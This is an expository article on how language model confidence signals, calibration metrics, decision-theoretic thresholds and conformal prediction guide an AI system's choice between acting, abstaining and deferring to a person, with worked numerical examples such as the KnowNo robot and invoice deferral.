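# Using language model confidence to decide when to abstain or defer

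## Confidence signals and the decisions they feed

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, called tokens. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so engineers look for a confidence signal, a number or phrase that estimates how likely an output is to be correct. With a good signal, a system can go ahead when confidence is high. When confidence is low, it can abstain by declining to answer or act, or defer by handing the case to a person or another model.

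Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans the robot's steps. The model writes four candidate steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The program then gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each letter. Say the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35 (invented figures). These probabilities may not match how often each option is correct, so Ren and colleagues run the same procedure on 400 scenarios for which people have marked the correct step, and use the results to set a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, both bowls stay on the list. The robot acts if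 only one option is left and asks for help if there are several. Here it asks, a person picks the plastic bowl, and a lower-level controller moves the arm.

The chain consists of a signal, an adjustment against labelled data, a rule that turns the adjusted signal into "act" or "defer", and a recipient who responds. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of how systems use confidence, describes a very similar template, with a score, an optional transformation, a policy that picks an action, and the new state that follows. Some systems skip the adjustment and compare the raw signal with a hand-picked threshold. KnowNo's adjustment takes fairly little work, since labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

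Each step can fail even when the others work. The 400 scenarios have to resemble the kitchens where the robot is later used. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers the robot's questions correctly. If a distracted owner picks the metal bowl, the earlier steps don't prevent the mistake.

### How systems obtain a signal

Verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. The prompt instructs the model to write a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" next to its answer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tests software agents in which the model gives a number between 0 and 1 with every action, plus a short explanation of its concerns and any missing information. This method needs only text output, which is an advantage because most commercial interfaces do not expose the model's internal probabilities. The drawback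 is that the number is itself generated text. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, report that models tend to produce high, rounded figures. They add that a stated figure may be accurate on average and still give little information about the computation behind a particular answer.

Token probability comes from the model's internal scores, or logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The natural measure for a whole sentence, the product of its tokens' probabilities, works badly because it falls as the sentence gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, even if the longer sentence describes the same plan. Paraphrases of the same plan also split the probability among themselves. Lettered options avoid both problems because a single token stands for each option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What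 They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study, found that the largest models it tested gave well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed the choices as (A), (B), (C) and the researchers read the probabilities of the letters. Replacing the last choice with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration because the models picked it too rarely. The robot's fifth option in KnowNo means much the same thing, so it may have the same problem, though KnowNo runs on different models.

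For open questions, which have no list of options, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being true. After the model answers, a second prompt repeats the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability of (A) is the confidence signal. Models are worse at judging their own answers than answers that people wrote, and without worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered uninformatively around 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt included worked examples, and also when it showed five sampled answers (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams and so on, for the third US president) before asking about one of them. Showing sampled answers helped with short answers but helped less with long ones such as computer code.

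Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and measure how far the answers agree. The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer, and then computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples in full agreement score 0, an 8–2 split scores 0.50 and a 5–5 split scores 0.69, so a higher value means less confidence. The method needs only the model's text output, but it multiplies the computation by the number of samples, which Matsnev considers prohibitive for agents that take many steps. Grouping is also difficult when the outputs are actions. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result,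 while two identical calls to an outside service may return different ones.

Conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo's cut-off, can work with any of these signals. It uses labelled examples to build a prediction set, a short list of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. That rate holds even if the underlying scores are inaccurate, but new cases must resemble the labelled ones in a precise sense, which the section on conformal prediction explains.

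### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the absolute numbers.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
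| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.5 | right | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. At 0.9, three of four answers are right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7, two of four are right, a gap of 0.20. At 0.5, there is no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14. Matsnev measured ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66 for agents running on GPT-5.1, which were overconfident in every case.

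The measure depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Applied to this table, that scheme would put one answer in each bin and give a value of 0.42. Published figures are comparable only when the binning is the same and the sample is large.

The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The last column adds up to 2.50, which gives a score of 0.25. Stating 50% confidence every time would also score 0.25, so this is a poor result for a signal that carries some information. A standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues describe, splits the score into three parts. The squared calibration gaps add 0.025, the spread of accuracy between the groups subtracts 0.015, and the remaining 0.24 depends only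 on the overall share of right answers, here 60%.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1 means perfect ranking. The table has 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 of them and 8 are ties, so the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63.

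Two extreme examples show that good calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties. The first model attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.21, but it can't help choose which cases to defer, since any threshold defers everything or nothing. The second model is also right 70% of the time, but it attaches 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones. Its average confidence of 97.8% is far too high, and its Brier score of 0.27 is worse than the first model's. A user who takes these confidences at face value and defers answers below 90% will defer nothing. With labelled examples, however, the user can see the pattern and set a threshold of 97%, which defers every error and nothing else.

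Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, consider it a major flaw of a popular ranking-based measure that it ignores over- and underestimated uncertainty as long as the order is right. Their reason is that a developer can derive a threshold from the costs of errors and deferrals, as the next section explains, only if the confidence scores are true probabilities. The developer can instead tune a threshold on data, but it will suit only one set of costs. Users with different costs need a new threshold, and new labelled data if the original set is no longer available.

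A simple adjustment can sometimes repair calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, at first appeared badly overconfident. Dividing the logits by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, this pulls every probability towards 50% without changing the ranking, so it cannot fix a confidence signal that ranks answers badly. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no such correction could undo.

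### Ignorance and ambiguity

Confidence may be low because the model lacks a fact or because the request is open to several readings, and a low score doesn't show which. The literature calls the first case epistemic uncertainty. A precise question about an obscure fact would be an example, and more training or a document search can supply the fact. Ambiguous requests are a main source of aleatoric uncertainty in language tasks. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", where the user has not named the sport. Only asking the user can settle which championship they meant.

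In the microwave case, uncertainty can come from missing knowledge or from an unstated preference. A model that knows metal bowls do not belong in a microwave can rule out the metal bowl and act. But if there are two plastic bowls on the counter, one red and one blue, more general knowledge will not tell the model which one the user wants. This difference matters when deciding whether to defer to a stronger model, which may have the missing knowledge but has no better access to the user's unstated preference.

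Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, stress that developers cannot train away uncertainty that arises because the user has supplied too little information. As evidence that it is common, they cite a count that found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, has different answers in different countries. They also doubt that there is a firm border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If the user hasn't named a country, the uncertainty is irreducible for a program that must answer at once but reducible for one that can ask. For deferral, it is more useful to know which action would remove the uncertainty than which type it is.

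A single confidence score does not show why a model is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because many shirts look alike or because the user gave no colour or size, and the score is the same in both cases. Matsnev has the model report its confidence in the chosen action and its uncertainty about the request separately, and requires it to ask a clarifying question whenever that uncertainty reaches 0.5. Matsnev tested this on two benchmarks after removing details from half the tasks, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were warranted with the share of unclear tasks they caught. On household tasks, averaged over five models, using two scores raised F1 by 36% over the better of two single-score methods. The gain was uneven, and GPT-5.1 caught about half of the unclear household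 requests but only a tenth of the unclear shopping requests.

Detecting ambiguity directly is also hard. Earlier methods generated several clarified versions of a question, had the model answer each one, and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues show that this measure can mislead when the model lacks the relevant facts. The model may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or give different answers to two wordings of one reading, which makes the question look ambiguous when it may not be. Their method instead measures only how many distinct readings the model generates and how evenly these are spread. This raised AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34, where 50 is chance, so the detector is still weak.

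*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to ordinary uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with AUROC reaching 0.904 on the TriviaQA benchmark. The method learns from questions labeled for ambiguity, which many applications don't have.

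## Decision theory: when to act and when to defer

How confident a system should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask first. An 80% chance of being right may be good enough for sorting holiday photos but far too low for a bank transfer. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to combine these two factors into a confidence threshold for acting.

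### The optimal threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the simplest case. A software agent makes a prediction that has probability p of being right. If the agent hands the case to a person, the person's time costs c_l. If it acts and is wrong, the error costs c_w, which is larger. Acting correctly costs nothing. On average, acting therefore costs (1 − p) × c_w and deferring costs c_l, so the agent should act only when

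(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, which means p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

The threshold for answering depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to asking. If a mistake is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. At 4 times as bad it is 75%, at 10 times it is 90%, and at 50 times it is 98%. When the stakes are high, a useful confidence signal therefore has to distinguish a 97% chance of being correct from a 99% chance. Verbalized confidence is poorly suited to this because its figures are high and rounded.

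Quizzes with penalties for wrong answers follow the same rule. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a blank scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is at least zero when p ≥ L/(1 + L). Compared with a right answer, a blank is 1 point worse and a wrong answer is 1 + L points worse, so the cost ratio is 1 + L. The earlier rule then gives the same threshold, because 1 − 1/(1 + L) equals L/(1 + L). For example, a penalty of 3 points corresponds to a cost ratio of 4 and a threshold of 75%.

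The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. Estienne and colleagues describe his 1957 paper on character recognition as perhaps the earliest to treat rejection as a decision with its own penalty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, dates the field to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. In Chow's rule, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c, and the system accepts its most likely answer if the probability is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know whether the probability is above this threshold. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system accepts the answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

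Chow assumed the probabilities were known, but in practice a model has to estimate them. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer. Estimates are especially doubtful for inputs unlike the training data. For these, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks the input before the model runs. This filter doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it can't learn from the model's mistakes.

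### What a biased signal costs

If deferring incurs a loss of 1 and an error incurs a loss of 4, an agent should act when its chance of being right is at least 75%. An agent that overstates its chances by 15 points will act when its true chance is 60%, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for deferring. An agent that understates its chances by 15 points will defer when its true chance is 89%, although acting would have an expected loss of only 0.44.

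DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a general version of this result. If the agent uses the optimal threshold but its estimates are off by a constant μ, it behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ, and its expected loss rises with the size of μ. The table shows this for an invented agent whose true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Overstatement | Acts from a true chance of | Average cost per case |
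|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75% | 0.75 |
| 5 points | 70% | 0.76 |
| 10 points | 65% | 0.79 |
| 15 points | 60% | 0.84 |
| 25 points | 50% | 1.00 |

Small biases do little harm because they change the decision only in close calls. In this example, the extra loss grows with the square of the bias, so tripling the bias from 5 to 15 points makes it nine times as large. Deferring every case would give an average loss of 1.00 per case, and an unbiased signal reduces that by 0.25. A bias of 15 points removes more than a third of that reduction, and a bias of 25 points removes all of it.

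Understatement would produce the same losses in this example, but only because the cases are spread evenly. For a model that is usually right, more cases lie between 75% and 90% than between 60% and 75%, so understating by 15 points would cause a larger loss than overstating by 15. The theorem covers only larger and smaller biases in the same direction, so it doesn't show whether 10 points of overconfidence are worse than 15 points of underconfidence.

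A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. The operator of the overconfident agent can subtract 15 points from every estimate, or keep the estimates and set the threshold at 90%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when the bias isn't constant, adjusting the threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration, just as recalibrating does, as long as accuracy never falls when confidence rises. Both methods need labelled cases to show how accurate the model is at each level of confidence.

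Their analysis also shows that miscalibration adds cost only when the confidence and the actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The added cost is then c_w times the distance between the accuracy and the threshold. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%. If a model attaches 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, acting is correct at either figure, so the 15-point gap adds no cost. If another model attaches 80% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, it acts when it should defer, which adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per case. The second model would still have the better ECE, because its gap is only 10 points.

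### When the helper can be wrong

The threshold rule treats deferral as a fixed price for a correct outcome. Research on learning to defer drops that assumption. It includes *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). If the helper is right with probability h on a given case, deferring costs c_l for asking plus (1 − h) × c_w for the helper's possible error. The system should defer when this total is below its own expected loss of (1 − p) × c_w. Rearranged, the condition is

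h − p > c_l/c_w.

Deferring is worthwhile only when the helper's advantage is larger than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. If the helper is perfect, h is 1 and the rule reduces to the threshold from the start of this section.

Whether to defer a case depends on how much more likely the person is to be right than the model, so the cases worth deferring may not be the ones where the model is least sure. Suppose a model processes invoices and can pass them to a clerk. If, to use invented figures, asking the clerk costs $1 and an error costs $4, deferring is worthwhile only when the clerk's chance of being right is more than 25 percentage points higher than the model's.

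| Invoice | Model's chance of being right | Clerk's chance | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged print | 50% | 55% | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Unusual tax code | 70% | 99% | 1.20 | 1.04 |

The model is 50% confident about the smudged invoice and 70% confident about the one that depends on the tax code. Deferring the smudged invoice is a waste of time because the clerk can hardly read it either. The other invoice is worth deferring because the clerk knows the tax code. This assignment costs 3.04 in total, whereas the 75% threshold defers both invoices and costs 3.84. No threshold on the model's confidence gives the lower-cost assignment, because any threshold that defers the invoice at 70% also defers the one at 50%.

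Learning such a rule requires records of how both the model and the helper did on similar cases, and the rule goes out of date when the helper changes. KnowNo avoids this problem by assuming that the person answers correctly, which is reasonable for questions about the person's own wishes but less so for questions about facts. The same comparison between model and helper applies when the helper is a stronger model.

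### Equal confidence, different chances

A calibrated model can still lead to poor decisions, because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Half of the answers are to routine questions, where the chance of being right is 95%, and half are to unusual ones, where it is 65%. If a wrong answer has a loss of 4 and a deferral has a loss of 1, the agent acts on every answer, with an average loss of 0.8. If it could tell the two kinds of question apart, it would act on the routine ones, with an average loss of 0.2, and defer the unusual ones, with a loss of 1 each. The overall average would fall to 0.6, while the ECE would still be zero.

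Grouping loss measures this hidden variation as the variance of the true chances among cases that share the same confidence, here 0.15² = 0.0225. A decision rule's regret is its shortfall against a decision-maker who knows every true chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split this regret into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. They prove that recalibrating and then applying the optimal threshold gives the best decisions possible from the confidence number alone. The remaining regret comes from grouping, and removing it requires information about the case itself.

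How much grouping loss matters depends on the threshold. If the true chances in the example were 85% and 75% instead of 95% and 65%, acting on every case would be at least as good as deferring, so the variation would cause no loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore give bounds on the regret instead of a single figure. With an average of 80% and a threshold of 75%, the variance can reach 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 without any case dropping below the threshold. Only variance above that guarantees a loss. In the example the excess is 0.0125, and multiplying it by the error cost of 4 gives a guaranteed loss of at least 0.05 per case. The lower bound can be far below the actual loss, which here is 0.2.

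*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' confidence scores can be biased for particular groups, such as people of specific nationalities, and that calibration methods aimed at average performance overlook this. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, though less in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The finding about instruction training is less certain than the others because an earlier version of the paper's abstract reported the opposite effect.

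The variation may also grow after deployment. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measured grouping loss in image classifiers and one language model, and the results suggested that it is greater on inputs that differ from the training data. The language model showed no sign of grouping loss on familiar inputs. Recalibration did not change grouping loss.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows that overconfidence in one subgroup can cancel underconfidence in another at every confidence level, so an auditor who only compares confidence with accuracy will miss both errors. An audit by subgroup alone can also miss errors, because those that depend only on the confidence level can cancel within each subgroup. A thorough audit therefore has to test by confidence level and by subgroup.

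Finding the subgroups is the hard part because questions aren't labelled as routine or unusual. Melo and colleagues' method looks for the subgroups automatically, estimates the likely loss from each decision, and sends the cases with the highest estimated loss to a stronger model. It was more accurate and cost less than competing ways of choosing which cases to send. Perez-Lebel and colleagues see promise in multicalibration, which calibrates confidence within many subgroups as well as overall. In their experiments on language tasks, it reduced regret more than ordinary recalibration did and required fewer resources than retraining the model.

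### Calibration for a given set of decisions

Predictions can't be fully accurate in every case, so it helps to know how much accuracy a particular decision needs. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with decision calibration. A user assigns a loss to each possible action under each outcome, then calculates an expected loss by treating the model's probabilities as true. Predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of users if this expected loss equals the actual average loss for every user in the set, under every decision rule that would be optimal for at least one of them.

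Users can therefore work out the average loss from their decisions in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. They also can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another user's losses.

Zhao and colleagues model the choice between answering and abstaining with users who lose nothing for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and β for replying "I don't know", where β differs between users. They prove that predictions are decision-calibrated for all of these users exactly when the confidence in the top answer is calibrated in the ordinary sense. If it is, no confidence threshold serves a user better than the one implied by their β. This guarantee covers only rules based on confidence alone, so it is consistent with the loss from grouping in the 80% example.

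Calibrated confidence in the top answer is not enough when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a program that files emails assigns 80% probability to "newsletter" for each of two emails. For the first, the remaining 20% is on "personal note", and misfiling a note has a loss of 2, so the expected loss from acting is 0.4. For the second, the remaining 20% is on "court summons", and misfiling a summons has a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 4. If deferring has a loss of 1, the program should file the first email and ask about the second, even though it is equally confident in the top answer for both. The user therefore needs reliable probabilities for the other options as well.

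Calibrating the whole list of probabilities would serve every possible user, but the amount of labelled data required can grow exponentially with the number of classes. For users who choose among a limited number of actions, Zhao and colleagues developed a recalibration method that needs an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. In tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, it led to better decisions than existing methods. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends the two guarantees to confidence that a model expresses in running text, provided that readers form calibrated forecasts from the text.

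These guarantees still hold only on average over a population. They also assume that the loss from a mistake does not depend directly on the input. A firm whose model is least reliable on its largest invoices would lose more than the calculation predicts, even with perfectly calibrated confidence.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A developer who knows users' losses from each outcome can evaluate a confidence signal directly by applying the right threshold and adding up the losses from the resulting decisions. Often these losses are unknown or differ between users. For this situation, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which applies the quiz rule at every possible threshold and averages the results.

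For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which by the formula L/(1 + L) makes t the optimal cut-off. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 90% to a penalty of 9 and 99% to a penalty of 99. A model that attaches confidence s to an answer counts as answering at every threshold up to s and as abstaining above it. Giving all thresholds equal weight and integrating from 0 to s produces a simple score for each answer:

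- a right answer scores s;
- a wrong answer scores s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. The Behavioral Alignment Score is the average score over all answers. Its maximum is 1, it has no minimum, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). Setting the derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), to zero gives s = p. Wu and colleagues prove that this remains true if some thresholds count more than others, as long as every threshold has some weight. A hospital could therefore give high thresholds more weight without rewarding a model for misstating its confidence.

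ECE may not reflect the danger of a few very confident errors because it averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Consider two invented models that are each right half the time. The first gives every answer 70% confidence, a gap of 20 points. The second gives half its answers 90% and the rest 50%, and is right half the time in both groups, so its gaps of 40 and 0 points also average 20. Their ECE is the same, but the first scores 0.10 and the second −0.05. A user with a threshold of 85% would defer every answer from the first model but act on half the answers from the second, half of which would be wrong.

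Real models differ in the same way. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, and each got about a fifth of them right. Their ECEs were 68.1% and 68.8%, and they had nearly equal results on a ranking measure, but their scores were −2.97 for Llama and −1.26 for Mistral. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

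The measure can also identify a confidence signal that is well calibrated but nearly useless. After recalibration on labelled examples, Llama's ECE fell to 1.5%, but its Behavioral Alignment Score rose only to 0.02, barely above the 0 for abstaining every time. By the formula for the expected score, giving every answer a calibrated confidence of 19% would also score about 0.02.

The choice to weight all thresholds equally makes the score penalize overconfidence much more than underconfidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives one right and one wrong answer. It scores −2.45 if it reports 99.9% confidence in both answers, compared with just above 0 if it reports 0.1% in both. Both cases get the same Brier score. A user for whom mistakes do little harm might well prefer the overconfident model, because it answers instead of deferring. Estienne and colleagues propose a metric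 that also averages over different penalties for deferring, but lets the user adjust how heavily confident errors count. They recommend the strictest setting when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

Grouping lowers the Behavioral Alignment Score. In the example with routine and unusual questions, attaching 80% to every answer scores 0.48, while attaching 95% to the routine questions and 65% to the unusual ones would score 0.54. ECE is zero in both cases. A developer who sees only the 0.48 can't tell whether a better signal exists or the questions are hard.

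## Conformal prediction: what the guarantee covers

The thresholds in the previous section work only if the confidence figures are accurate probabilities, either as produced or after correction. Conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, does not require this. It guarantees a rate called coverage, which is how often a prediction set contains the correct option. Coverage does not measure how often the system is right when it acts alone.

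### Building a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for image classifiers, and the same steps work for a language model that chooses among lettered options:

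1. Give each of the n labelled cases a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a coverage level, 1 − α. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose there are 19 labelled cases. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the procedure keeps options with a probability of 0.30 or more. A new case with probabilities of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07 then yields a set of two options, and a robot running KnowNo would ask a question. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 19th score. If that score is 0.95, an option needs a probability of only 0.05, so all three options stay in the set. For 99% coverage, the procedure would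 need a 20th score, but there are only 19. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that the cut-off is then infinite, so every set contains every option.

The proof of coverage is a counting argument. The correct option of the new case has a score, even though we don't yet know which option is correct. This score and the 19 calibration scores can be ranked together. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 18th smallest calibration score, and the correct option stays in the set. If it ranks 19th or 20th, the correct option is excluded. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%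 when no scores are tied. With other sample sizes, rounding up can raise coverage by at most 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on the quality of the probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise would give valid coverage, but the sets would be random selections of options, large enough to include the right one at the chosen rate. A robot can therefore meet a statistical target with a badly miscalibrated model. Calibration on labelled cases compensates for the poor probabilities by making the sets larger, so the robot asks more questions.

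Other scores produce different sets at the same coverage. One alternative adds up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards until it reaches the correct one, so the three options above would score 0.62, 0.93 and 1.00. The simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. For deferral, average set size matters less than how many sets contain a single option, because a set of two triggers a question just as a set of four does. Ren and colleagues suggested designing sets to contain a single option as often as possible, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a method that balances this aim against average size.

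### From coverage to task success

KnowNo lets the robot act alone only when the prediction set contains a single option, and otherwise asks a helper to choose. Ren and colleagues prove that the robot's success rate is therefore at least as high as the coverage, provided that the helper makes no mistakes and the robot can carry out the chosen step. If the set contains the right option, either the robot takes it or the helper picks it, so the robot can fail only when the right option is missing. At 90% coverage, that happens in at most 10% of tasks.

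When a prediction set omits the correct option, the consequence depends on how many options the set contains. If it contains several, a helper who makes no mistakes will notice the omission and stop the robot, so the task fails without a wrong action, but if it contains only one, the robot carries out that wrong option without anyone checking.

The guarantee does not limit how often the system asks for help. A robot whose prediction sets always contained every option would ask every time, and it would always succeed if its helper made no mistakes. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good confidence signal unless the robot also rarely asks for help.

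Some tasks have several right answers, as when a person asks for a soda and would be happy with either of two brands. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The prediction sets contain that option at the chosen rate, and the guarantee of task success follows by the same argument.

### Plans with several steps

The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of steps in a plan. If a task has five steps and each step's set has 90% coverage, all five sets contain the right step only 59% of the time when misses are independent, and this can fall to 50% when they are not. Raising coverage to 98% at each step would guarantee 90% for the plan, but this is more cautious than necessary if misses tend to occur together. Another problem is that the steps are not exchangeable, because each action changes the situation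 the robot faces next.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole plan as one case. For each calibration scenario, they follow the correct plan, record the probability of the correct step at each point and keep the lowest. The score is one minus that probability, so a plan whose correct steps had probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90 scores 0.65. They then run the split conformal procedure on these scores. The rank argument applies because whole scenarios are exchangeable, even though the steps within them are not.

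Suppose the resulting cut-off is again 0.70, so a plan belongs in the set if its least likely step has a probability of at least 0.30. The robot cannot check a whole plan in advance, because it sees later situations only when it reaches them. However, the least likely step meets the 0.30 threshold exactly when every step does, so the robot can apply the threshold to each step as it arises. The correct step will be in every set exactly when the correct plan would have been in the plan-level set.

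The calibration plans include only situations that follow from correct steps. This is enough because the robot stays on the correct path as long as each set contains the right step and the helper makes no mistakes. If a set leaves out the right step, the robot may end up in situations unlike any in the calibration data, but that task already counts as a failure in the calculation.

Longer tasks require more help at each step. The lowest of ten probabilities is usually smaller than the lowest of two, so calibrating on long plans gives a lower threshold, which more options pass.

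### Average coverage and coverage for each group

Coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is 90%. A household robot could likewise meet a 90% target while failing at every task that involves medicines, if those are a tenth of its tasks.

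Conditional coverage, the stronger property people often have in mind, would mean at least 90% coverage for every possible input. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates a known theorem that conformal methods cannot provide this without degenerate sets, such as ones that contain every possible answer. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that confuse the two properties and wrongly describe ordinary conformal sets as measures of uncertainty for individual inputs.

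Developers can get a separate guarantee for each group they identify in advance by calibrating on that group alone, but each group then needs enough labelled cases. A group that makes up 2% of 400 calibration scenarios supplies only eight. For 90% coverage, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest score. With only eight scores it is set to infinity, and the robot would ask about every task in that group. If nobody has identified the group, its low coverage goes unnoticed, much like the grouping loss in the previous section.

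Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each size of prediction set, a check that needs no list of groups. If a system acts unaided only when the set contains one option, coverage among those sets is the share of its unaided actions that are right.

### Changed conditions and small samples

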